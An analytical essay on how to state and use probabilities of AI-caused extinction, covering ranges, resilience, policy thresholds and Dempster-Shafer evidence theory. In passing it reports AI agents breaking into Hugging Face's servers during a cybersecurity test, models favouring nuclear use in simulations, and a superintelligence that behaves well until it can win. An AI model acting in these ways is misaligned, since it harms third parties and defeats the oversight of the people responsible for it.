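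People who distrust a single number often give a range, but a range such as "1% to 40%" has at least three common meanings.

A range may come from a sensitivity test, which recalculates the risk with low figures for every stage and then with high ones. Carlsmith's range of 0.1% to 40% is an example. The ends of such a range show how far the estimate can move, but not how likely those extremes are. Suppose each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance of being as low as its low figure. The chance that all six are that low is one in a million if the stages vary independently, but one in ten if they always move together.

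The range may instead describe a group, with the most optimistic member at 1% and the most pessimistic at 40%, even though every member could be quite sure of their own figure. Larger groups also tend to have more extreme answers, so a survey of 300 people may have a wider range than a survey of ten even if the typical disagreement is the same. A range that covers the middle half of the answers avoids most of this problem.

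A range may also be one person's prediction of their own future view: "If I studied this for a month, I would probably end up somewhere between 1% and 40%." This still commits them to a single probability now, because a consistent person's current credence is the average of the credences they expect to have later. If they thought they would end up at exactly 1% or 40%, with an even chance of each, their credence today should be 20.5%. If it is 5%, they must think the chance of ending up at 40% is only about one in ten. Unless they also give a central figure, the reader can't tell whether their current credence is 20.5% or 5%.

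Some people who give a range mean that the evidence does not justify any single probability. This claim differs from all three, and Belief and Plausibility are one way to express it.

### Reporting resilience

According to the EA Forum's *Credal resilience*, a credence is more resilient the less we expect it to change in response to new evidence. Two people can both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, one after tossing it a thousand times and the other after only hearing that it might be biased. Ten heads in a row would barely change the first person's estimate but should change the second's a lot.

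In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis (2020) recommends stating both the exact estimate and its resilience. His example is the chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan within the year. A forecaster could say 12%, rather than "about 10%" or "pretty unlikely", and add that five more hours of work would probably move the figure by about six percentage points. The forecaster could also predict what a better-informed judge would say, for instance by giving a range that is 95% likely to contain the median superforecaster's answer.

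Lewis mainly argues that vagueness loses information. Readers can't tell whether "roughly 10%" allows for 30%, and rounding 12% to 10% introduces an error of a sixth into every calculation that uses it. These errors compound when probabilities are multiplied. Six stages with a probability of 64% each give a combined probability of 6.9%, but rounding each to 60% gives 4.7%. Lewis also cites forecasting research in which rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points made their scores worse. Rounding to the nearest five did no detectable harm, and less skilled forecasters' answers could be rounded more coarsely before their scores suffered. For catastrophic risks, even rounding to the nearest percentage point may be too coarse, since it turns 0.4% into zero.

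Stating an estimate's resilience also gives researchers a prediction they can test. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but someone who expects their estimate to move by six percentage points after more study can do the study and check whether it does. Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5% to more than 10% in about a year, which gave readers evidence about its resilience that they could not get from the 5% alone.

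Resilience is hardest to judge for one-off events about which we lack knowledge. A contributor to the EA Forum's entry pointed out that these are the most important uses of the idea, while the entry's example was a repeated random process. The number of past coin tosses shows how resilient an estimate should be, but a forecaster making an estimate about AI has to guess, and the guess depends on the kind of evidence. A person may expect another week of reading to change nothing and still expect the next two years of AI progress to change their estimate a great deal, so a statement of resilience should specify which kind of evidence it means. Some listeners will also hear "12%" as a claim to expertise and ignore any statement of resilience that follows. Lewis accepts that the extra words aren't always worth it, but thinks they are when the stakes are high.

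A resilient credence can also be wrong. Neither the skeptics nor the worried group moved very far after eight weeks of reading and argument, yet at least one group's view was still far from whatever probability the evidence supports.

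## Whether these probabilities should guide policy

A government that acts on an estimate of catastrophic risk may have to defend the estimate to a company that loses a product, or to voters who would rather spend the money on hospitals. In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no government could defend any existing estimate of human extinction by AI in this way. They object to basing public policy on these estimates, especially costly restrictions such as a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download. They do not object in principle to giving one-off events a probability, and they think such forecasts might help companies and other private decision-makers.

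Their argument has three premises:

- Governments should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to justify it in public.
- A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by induction from similar past cases, by deduction from a reliable theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgment.
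- Estimates of extinction by AI have no such support.

### Who has to justify what

The demand for public justification is reasonable, but it applies to inaction too. If AI might kill people who never agreed to the risk, a government that lets companies develop it also owes those people an explanation. Its belief that the risk is small is as controversial as the opposite belief. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. A reader replied that uncertainty counts against inaction as well as against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that prediction has no past cases or proven theory behind it either.

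Officials may not need to justify an exact figure. If a policy would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, they only have to defend the claim that the risk is higher than that.

The list of three methods seems complete for an estimate taken as a whole, but an estimate built from stages, like Carlsmith's, can have good support for some stages and almost none for others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can prove their skill at predicting AI milestones, though in 2024 they thought the available milestones meant little. For example, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question only required AI to do well on graduate exams. After two more years of progress, the evidence that powerful AI is coming no longer depends on exams. The case against the numbers is strongest for the later stages, in which people lose control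 of such systems and die as a result.

### Past cases, theories and track records

Inductive estimates of those later stages have little past evidence to draw on. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% if the insurer used a different set of past accidents. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have to choose between comparisons with the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.

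Even plentiful data can leave an estimate of extinction risk unreliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal starts with a trend that researchers found in the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extrapolating it to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years, but titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The data span about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation spans seven more. If the trend curved slightly downward, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller.

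Deduction works better for asteroids than for AI. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Researchers theorizing about AI have mostly tried to predict how much computing power it would need, often by comparison with the brain, but those predictions don't address whether people could control it.

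Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about AI extinction. That was truer in 2024 than it is now. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone who had thought AI agents were very unlikely to attack a real company during a test should have revised that view. But we can't infer from the incident how often such behavior would end in extinction, so it can't justify putting the probability of extinction at 10% rather than 1%.

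That leaves the forecaster's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores cannot be used to tell who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score.

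This number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the outcomes outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, it would take only about 800. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates small risks in general. The more serious objection is that they still wouldn't know whether skill at judging small risks carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we wouldn't believe someone who announced that aliens were about to land just because they had a brilliant record of predicting elections.

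They suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because of the logarithmic score, a scoring rule with an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens. They say this leads someone who is unsure of a small risk to report the high end of their range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, people get the best expected score by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider plausible, weighted by how likely they think each is to be right. For someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% equally likely to be right, the average is 0.505%, which is their actual credence and not an exaggeration.

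Their point about selection is more convincing. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and then they mostly talk to one another. Carlsmith says the friends and colleagues he discusses AI risk with are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about it. Selection is a reason to distrust the size of an estimate, but it doesn't show how much to lower it.

### Deciding without a number

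Officials who refuse to use a probability still have to make decisions. Carlsmith observes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even if we make no explicit forecast. Suppose a research program costs $8 billion and would remove 1% of whatever risk of extinction exists, and a government values each of the world's eight billion lives at $1 million. The program breaks even when

risk × 1% × $8,000 trillion = $8 billion,

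which means a risk of 0.01%. A government that rejects the program only because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, an essay about choosing charities, that people who refuse to put a number on something usually end up giving it no weight, and that a rough estimate would be less wrong. A commenter answered that we can instead suspend judgment about the total consequences and decide for other reasons, such as a duty or a different moral theory. That is a fair reply, and it means we can't infer a government's beliefs from its budget. But a government that decides this way should say what its other reasons are.

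Numbers also make it harder to be vague. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander imagines a team of experts who think a landing on Mars by 2050 is unlikely. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might plan differently for each. He argues that giving a number doesn't mean claiming to know a lot, since anyone can ask how much evidence supports it.

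Numerical forecasts gave readers more information than verbal ones in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Some commentators wrote that Russia probably would not invade, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Forecasters on Metaculus meanwhile raised their combined probability from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. Readers could see how likely the forecasters thought an invasion was and that their estimate was rising. One good forecast proves little, though, and this question had a near deadline and some useful precedents.

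Carlsmith includes numbers in his report because he thinks they communicate his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. The reviews of his report support this view. Garfinkel and Lifland gave a figure for every premise, so readers can see exactly where the reviewers disagree.

None of this fully answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. They largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, but a number can be the clearest way to state a belief and still be a poor justification for restricting other people. They also doubt that officials interpret these numbers as intended. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, but Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for people whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

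It would be odd, though, to exclude expert judgment from policy altogether. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that risk managers routinely rely on rough and disputed probabilities. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either. But they understood the part that failed because they had designed it, and nobody has that kind of knowledge of a superintelligence.

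### The complaints of autumn 2026

After Hubinger's post, critics objected more to anyone using such numbers in public than to governments using them. Gold argues that a percentage from an insider implies expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists in the Covid pandemic could study infected populations and earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. He notes that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that Coxon had spent three years training models. He does not object to technical people using probabilities to compare their beliefs, and he wants them to warn the public, but without "a made-up probability".

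*'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) make similar complaints. Shendruk calls the figure a hunch with a percent sign, backed by its author's reputation rather than by data. She repeats the mistake of giving Hubinger's deadline as 2030.

Gold is right about the way many readers will interpret the number. His point about short careers matters less, because a longer career would not supply the missing data. Even Geoffrey Hinton, after decades of work on neural networks, told the BBC that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate. Leaving out the number would not solve the problem, because "AI could kill all humans" sounds just as alarming when Anthropic's head of alignment science says it, and readers would have to guess whether he means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. Adding a sentence that says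 the figure is a personal judgment and explains its basis would deal with most of Gold's objection.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) observes that people make forecasts to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to help with decisions. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want but never seriously asked what kind of machine would supply it. Much of the demand turned out to be for laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast of the total would not have helped the planners choose what to build.

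Harford accepts that we need serious discussions about regulating AI, including how to stop it from killing everyone, but he questions whether exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to begin them. The mainframe example supports him. A minister who learns only that the risk is 10% doesn't know whether to worry about bioweapons, runaway AI research or a gradual loss of control, and each calls for different laws. But Hubinger's number got people's attention, and a list of premises without it might not have. The number is most useful when the reasoning behind it follows immediately.

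### Whose interests the numbers serve

Some critics also say that talk of extinction benefits the AI industry. Shendruk thinks that somebody usually profits from the hype, and that it distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Her examples include scammers who used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price criticizes at length, claimed that the image of an all-powerful AI attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

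A speaker's motive for making a claim is a reason to discount their word, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. If Anthropic's employees would announce a 10% risk whether or not they believed it, we should ignore the announcement and return to our earlier estimate, not conclude that the risk is small.

It also isn't obvious what the industry gains. Hubinger's post helped inspire a call for an international treaty, which might slow his employer down, but a ban on freely downloadable models would hurt the competitors of companies that keep their models closed. *Nature*'s editors feared that talk of extinction would weaken regulation, while Narayanan and Kapoor fear that it will lead to draconian regulation. The charge also doesn't fit some speakers well. Hinton, for example, resigned from Google in 2023 partly so that he could speak about the danger.

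Shendruk shows that reported AI incidents are increasing, but not that warnings about extinction have drawn attention away from them. Harford worries more about other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics. When he looked at the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, the AI forecasters gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and less than 5% for one caused by AI. If both figures are right, causes other than AI carry a risk of at least 3.5%, so a government that thought only about AI would neglect a large part of the danger.

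### "You cannot rule it out"

Many people who argue for acting on these risks claim only that the probability is not negligible. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, objects to how easily people reach that claim. His main example concerns the value of preventing extinction. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, surviving this one would gain it only about four more centuries on average. Preventing extinction now has astronomical value only if the risk later falls to almost nothing and stays there for a very long time, an idea known as the "time of perils" hypothesis. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is implausible and lacks good evidence. He says its defenders often reply that it surely deserves at least a 1% chance, and that 1% is enough when so many future lives are at stake.

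Thorstad answers that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities. For example, perhaps everyone in the future will spend their lives tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Nobody can prove that this won't happen, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the distant future exclude one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities, and giving one a 1% chance is a strong claim that needs justification. An argument that needs three separate claims, each with a 1% chance given the ones before it, has only a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding.

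Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example, replies that Thorstad has misread his point, which was about how expected value works. He argues that showing the time of perils is "probably false" does not refute the case for preventing extinction, because a 1% chance would still be enough to support it. He agrees that people may give the idea a negligible probability if they sincerely think the evidence warrants one, but he denies that everyone must start there. In *X-risk agnosticism* he offers reasons for taking the idea seriously. Humanity might spread so far among the stars that no single disaster could reach everyone, or well-aligned AI might become much better at preventing disasters than at causing them.

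Chappell is right about what it takes to dismiss a risk, and Thorstad is right that ignorance alone does not justify a figure like 1%. titotal illustrates Thorstad's point with an imaginary friend, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, Ed says 5%, because he thinks it would be arrogant to go lower. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

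The claim that AI could cause extinction has much more support than the claim about the carols. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, researchers have described ways it could go wrong, and existing systems have sometimes behaved badly. This is enough that anyone who says the risk is below one in a million should have to justify that figure, but it does not establish whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. The case for action does not depend on the time of perils hypothesis, because the people alive today are reason enough to prevent extinction. The eight million expected lives in Gowers's calculation do not include any future generations.

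### A lower bar for larger harms

Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Emergency rooms treat many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. The more disastrous a possible failure, Price says, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk that AI poses to the whole species.

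An obvious objection is that this would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that the problem does not arise for AI, because experts give probabilities that are "very far from tiny". But Narayanan and Kapoor consider those same probabilities baseless, so this reply won't persuade them. Price argues more convincingly that people who want to set the warning aside should show that they have allowed for the possibility that they are wrong. He says *Nature*'s editors dismissed the concerns of leading AI researchers without comparable expertise on the other side.

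His slogan is about when to take a warning seriously, which is a much smaller step than halting an industry. A doctor needs less evidence to order a blood test for a patient with chest pain than to operate. A policy should require less evidence the more harm it might prevent, and more evidence the greater the burden it imposes.

### Which policies depend on the figure

This table repeats the research program calculation for more drastic policies, using invented costs and effects and again valuing each life at $1 million.

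| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research program | $8 billion | 1% | 0.01% |
| Mandatory testing and strict security for the most powerful models | $400 billion | 5% | 0.1% |
| Worldwide halt to advanced AI | $80 trillion | 50% | 2% |

On these assumptions, both the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament (0.38% by 2100) and the median AI expert (3%) should support the first two policies, but only the expert should support a halt. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% would justify none of them. So governments can often ignore the difference between 3% and 10%, but whether they should stop an industry may depend on whether the risk is 0.3% or 3%.

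The effect of a policy can be as uncertain as the risk. If a halt removed only a tenth of the danger, for instance because some countries carried on in secret, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 10%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make extinction more likely, no estimate of the risk could justify a halt on these grounds. People who agree that the risk is 10% can therefore disagree about whether to support a halt.

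Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Security at AI companies, public reporting of incidents and defenses against engineered viruses are good candidates, since they would also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics. The 2026 expert panel put the chance of an AI-driven disaster much smaller than extinction at 62% by 2050, which might justify some of these policies on its own. The reader who objected that uncertainty cuts both ways sensibly added that the policies should also be good ones if the risk turns out to be high. A voluntary code of conduct might not meet that condition, since it could do very little good if the risk is high, even if it does no harm if the risk is low.

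Chappell reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. He considers anything from 0.1% to 5% a reasonable estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes this century, and leans toward 1%, though he admits these are "basically made-up numbers". People who live near a nuclear plant want it to employ safety engineers even if they think a meltdown very unlikely. Likewise, he thinks society should spend something on reducing existential risk unless it can rule the danger out with extreme confidence, perhaps to below one in a million, but should not devote nearly everything to the cause. Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute for a similar reason. He didn't know how worried he ought to be, and with so much at stake he wanted more people to study the question.

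Governments could agree in advance on events that would trigger expensive restrictions. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. The skeptic gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the skeptic could not consistently raise the extinction estimate above one in 10,000. The colleague, who expects the attack, might move only from 10% to 10.2%. They would still be at least a thousandfold apart, but they could both have agreed beforehand that such an attack should lead to tighter controls. Officials could then defend the controls by pointing to something everyone had seen. This works only for dangers that give a warning, so the controls would come too late against a superintelligence that behaved well until it could win.

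## Separating evidence from ignorance

Whether to halt AI development may depend both on how large the risk of extinction is and on how much anyone knows about it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability hides how much is known. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

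The answers give two numbers from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. Both run from 0 to 1, and the capital letters distinguish them from the everyday words.

### A die with three unseen sides

Lohn explains the two numbers with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is the next roll to show a star?

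Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, and only one of them has a star. The Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has one. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. If you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, you will estimate the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, which is the share of the die you haven't seen. If you looked at every side, the gap would close and both numbers would equal the probability of rolling a star, though the roll would still be random.

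Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the engineering example of a system that has failed because of one of three components. An expert on the first component gives it a 30% chance of being the cause and knows nothing about the other two. The usual approach is to give each of the others 35%, which is a precise claim about components the expert has never studied. In evidence theory, the expert can assign the remaining 70% to the pair without dividing it, so each has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 0.7.

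Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe resembles the unseen sides of the die. He cites a study in which AI models favored using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That frequency is precise, but nobody knows how much leaders in a real crisis would defer to an AI system.

### Two experts who both say 25%

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

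To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn divides C by C + N. Two very different triplets can then give the same answer:

| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

Suppose two experts each put the probability of a catastrophe at 25%. The first claims to know everything relevant, and three quarters of that evidence points to safety. More research would not change this estimate, so a policymaker who trusts the expert has no reason to wait. The second expert has almost no evidence either way. In that case, a policymaker should expect the 25% to change a lot as evidence comes in, and may want to pay for research before doing anything drastic.

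However, the conversion rule is questionable because it assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same way as the evidence we have. That may be reasonable for a die when we have seen half its sides, but in the second triplet it means extrapolating from 0.4% of the evidence. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 49.9% instead of 25%. An expert with weak evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.2, 0, 0.8], would get a probability of 100% under Lohn's rule. This supports his advice to ask experts for their probability separately, because nobody can reliably work it out from the other two answers.

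Lohn also uses triplets to reexamine the skeptics and worried participants who debated AI in 2023. The skeptics began with a median probability of 0.1% and the worried group with 25%, but both could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe. The skeptics' triplet might have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence for safety and how much remained unknown. Lohn doubts that this was the case. The arguments each side relied on suggest a high C for the worried group and a high N for the skeptics, although nobody asked the participants the extra questions.

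Plausibility alone is a poor guide to how worried to be. Someone who knows nothing about AI has the triplet [0, 0, 1], and so must give extinction a Plausibility of 1. If they were equally ignorant about the distant future, they would give the same Plausibility to Thorstad's world of compulsory Christmas carols. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so lead governments to act more aggressively. Without the Belief beside it, readers could conclude from such a number only that nobody can rule the danger out.

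### Combining two experts' evidence

Evidence theory treats an expert rather like a witness in court. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect of murder, the Belief in the suspect's guilt is 0.8. The other 0.2 counts as ignorance rather than evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

Suppose one expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.2, 0, 0.8], and another has only evidence against it, [0, 0.6, 0.4]. The standard way to combine them is Dempster's rule, which starts by multiplying each part of one triplet by each part of the other. Leaving out the parts that are zero, the products are:

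| | First expert: catastrophe (0.2) | First expert: ignorance (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **Second expert: no catastrophe (0.6)** | 0.12, conflict | 0.48, no catastrophe |
| **Second expert: ignorance (0.4)** | 0.08, catastrophe | 0.32, ignorance |

Where one expert is ignorant, the weight goes to the outcome the other's evidence supports. The 0.12 is the weight on both experts' evidence being right, which is impossible because a catastrophe can't both happen and not happen. Dempster's rule discards this conflict and divides the remaining weights by 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 so that they add up to 1. The result is about [0.09, 0.55, 0.36], which means a Belief of 0.09 and a Plausibility of 0.45.

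The rule assumes that the experts have independent evidence. Lohn gives the example of two experts with triplets of [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Their combined Belief is 0.32, higher than either expert's own. That makes sense if each has found something the other hasn't. But if both have read the same articles, the rule counts those articles twice.

The example also shows why an analyst can't start from probabilities alone. If the two experts had said only "15%" and "20%", the analyst would have to guess whether the remaining 85% and 80% stood for ignorance or for evidence of safety. The combined Belief is 0.32 if they stood for ignorance, but 0.04 if they stood for evidence of safety.

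For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to 1. This works well when the triplets are similar. But with [0.2, 0, 0.8] and [0, 0.6, 0.4], each expert's zero cancels the other's evidence, and the result is [0, 0, 1], which means complete ignorance.

### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published a counterexample to Dempster's rule, which Sentz and Ferson retell. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumor 1%. Another is 99% sure that it is a concussion and also gives a tumor 1%. The tumor is the only diagnosis on which they overlap at all, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Once the rule has discarded the conflict and divided by what is left, the Belief in a tumor is

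0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1.

Both doctors thought a tumor very unlikely, but Dempster's rule makes it certain. The same could happen with forecasts about AI. If one expert gave 99% to a good future and 1% to permanent disempowerment, and another gave 99% to extinction and 1% to permanent disempowerment, the rule would make disempowerment certain.

Lohn accepts that his methods can give paradoxical results and calls this an important shortcoming. The main alternative he offers is Yager's rule, which counts conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. For the two AI experts in the earlier example, Yager's rule changes the result only from [0.09, 0.55, 0.36] to [0.08, 0.48, 0.44], but it makes a much larger difference for the doctors. Sentz and Ferson describe other rules, including simple averaging and a rule that assumes only that at least one doctor is right.

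| Rule | Belief in a tumor | Plausibility of a tumor |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 1 | 1 |
| Yager's rule | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Averaging | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| At least one doctor is right | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Yager's rule avoids the false certainty but loses the doctors' one point of agreement, that a tumor is improbable. Logarithmic pooling, which Lohn recommends for shared evidence, fails in the same way as Dempster's rule. The results in the last two rows come closest to what a sensible patient would conclude.

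Defenders of Dempster's rule attribute the problem to the inputs. *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for the R package dst, cites Rolf Haenni's argument that the trouble comes from how Zadeh modeled the case. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a plausibility of exactly zero. If both doctors are completely reliable, meningitis and concussion are impossible, and a tumor is the only remaining diagnosis.

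We can fix this by allowing a 1% chance that each doctor's judgment is worthless and counting that 1% as ignorance. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion a Belief of 0.49 each and the tumor 0.015. Ord and colleagues recommend much the same correction for risk estimates, and Lohn builds it into his method by letting analysts scale down an expert's certainty. If an analyst considers an expert 30% reliable, the expert's triplet of [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

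Other critics argue in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* that the fault lies in the rule and the foundations of the theory. Even if they are wrong, the rule is a bad fit for the AI debate. Sentz and Ferson think it may be justified when the sources are reliable and conflict little, or when the conflict doesn't matter for the decision. AI experts disagree a great deal, their reliability is part of the dispute, and many of them have read the same arguments.

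### A committee of probabilities

Philosophers also represent thin evidence with imprecise probability, which models a person's state of mind as a set of probability functions, each giving an exact probability to every claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The person is committed only to what all the members agree on.

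A committee can show the difference between the two coins in the earlier example, one well tested and one that might be biased. Its members all give the well-tested coin about a 50% chance of landing heads, but their estimates for the untested coin range from 0% to 100%.

For some questions, there is no special reason to choose even 50%. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems to go beyond the evidence.

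Daniel Ellsberg devised a choice that suggests people treat thin evidence differently from strong evidence. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single assignment of probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. A range of probabilities can explain both, because if the probability of blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, a cautious person who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning will choose this way. A simpler explanation may be that people suspect whoever offers the bet can rig the mix of blue and yellow.

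Stefánsson applies the idea to catastrophes. If we know only that the chance of a climate catastrophe is between 10% and 20%, we can represent our uncertainty by all the probability functions that put it in that range. He thinks we know less about AI, and lack even the evidence to compare its risk with that of other events. If he is right, we would overstate what we know by giving even a wide range for AI risk, unless it covered nearly everything from 0% to 100%.

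### Deciding and learning with a range

A range of probabilities may not be enough to make a decision. Suppose a ticket pays $6 if Lohn's die shows a star. If the probability of a star is 1/3, the ticket is worth $2 on average, so you should refuse to pay $2.50 for it. If you know only that the probability is between 1/6 and 4/6, the ticket is worth between $1 and $4 on average, and you can't tell from the range alone whether to pay $2.50.

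The worldwide halt to AI in the earlier table had the same problem. Under that table's assumptions, the halt was worthwhile if the risk was above 2%. If the members of a minister's committee hold estimates ranging from the skeptics' final 0.12% to the worried group's 20%, they will split on whether to support it.

Decision rules can break the tie. Stefánsson describes one, Maxmin expected utility, which picks the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Halting and carrying on both have their worst expected result if the risk is 20%, so the minister would act as if 20% were correct and order the halt. One pessimist on the committee would be enough to cause this, however many of the other members were skeptics. Stefánsson considers the rule arguably too cautious and mentions a version that also gives some weight to the best expected result. In this example, weighting the best and worst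 results equally would have the same effect as assuming a risk of about 10%. The minister would again be acting on a single probability, and would have to defend the weights instead.

Elga objects that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a guaranteed gain. One bet on a coin of unknown bias loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and a second bet reverses these payoffs. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if the chance of heads could be anything, each bet's expected value ranges from a loss of $10 to a gain of $15, so the person might reasonably refuse first one and then the other. Other philosophers answered that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both, and Elga has conceded this.

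A more serious problem is that the interval may never narrow, which philosophers call belief inertia. A committee member who starts at 0% or 100% stays there whatever the evidence. Excluding those members doesn't help if the committee still includes every value in between, because however strong the evidence is, some members will start too close to 0% or 100% for it to move them far. The range will still run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

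Evidence can narrow a range that starts out narrower than 0% to 100%, but it may widen it first. Suppose a committee puts the risk between 0.1% and 40%, then sees evidence that is five times as likely to appear when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. Its new range is 0.5% to 77%. Ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength would bring the whole range above 99.9%, but nobody can count on receiving so many clear warnings before a catastrophe.

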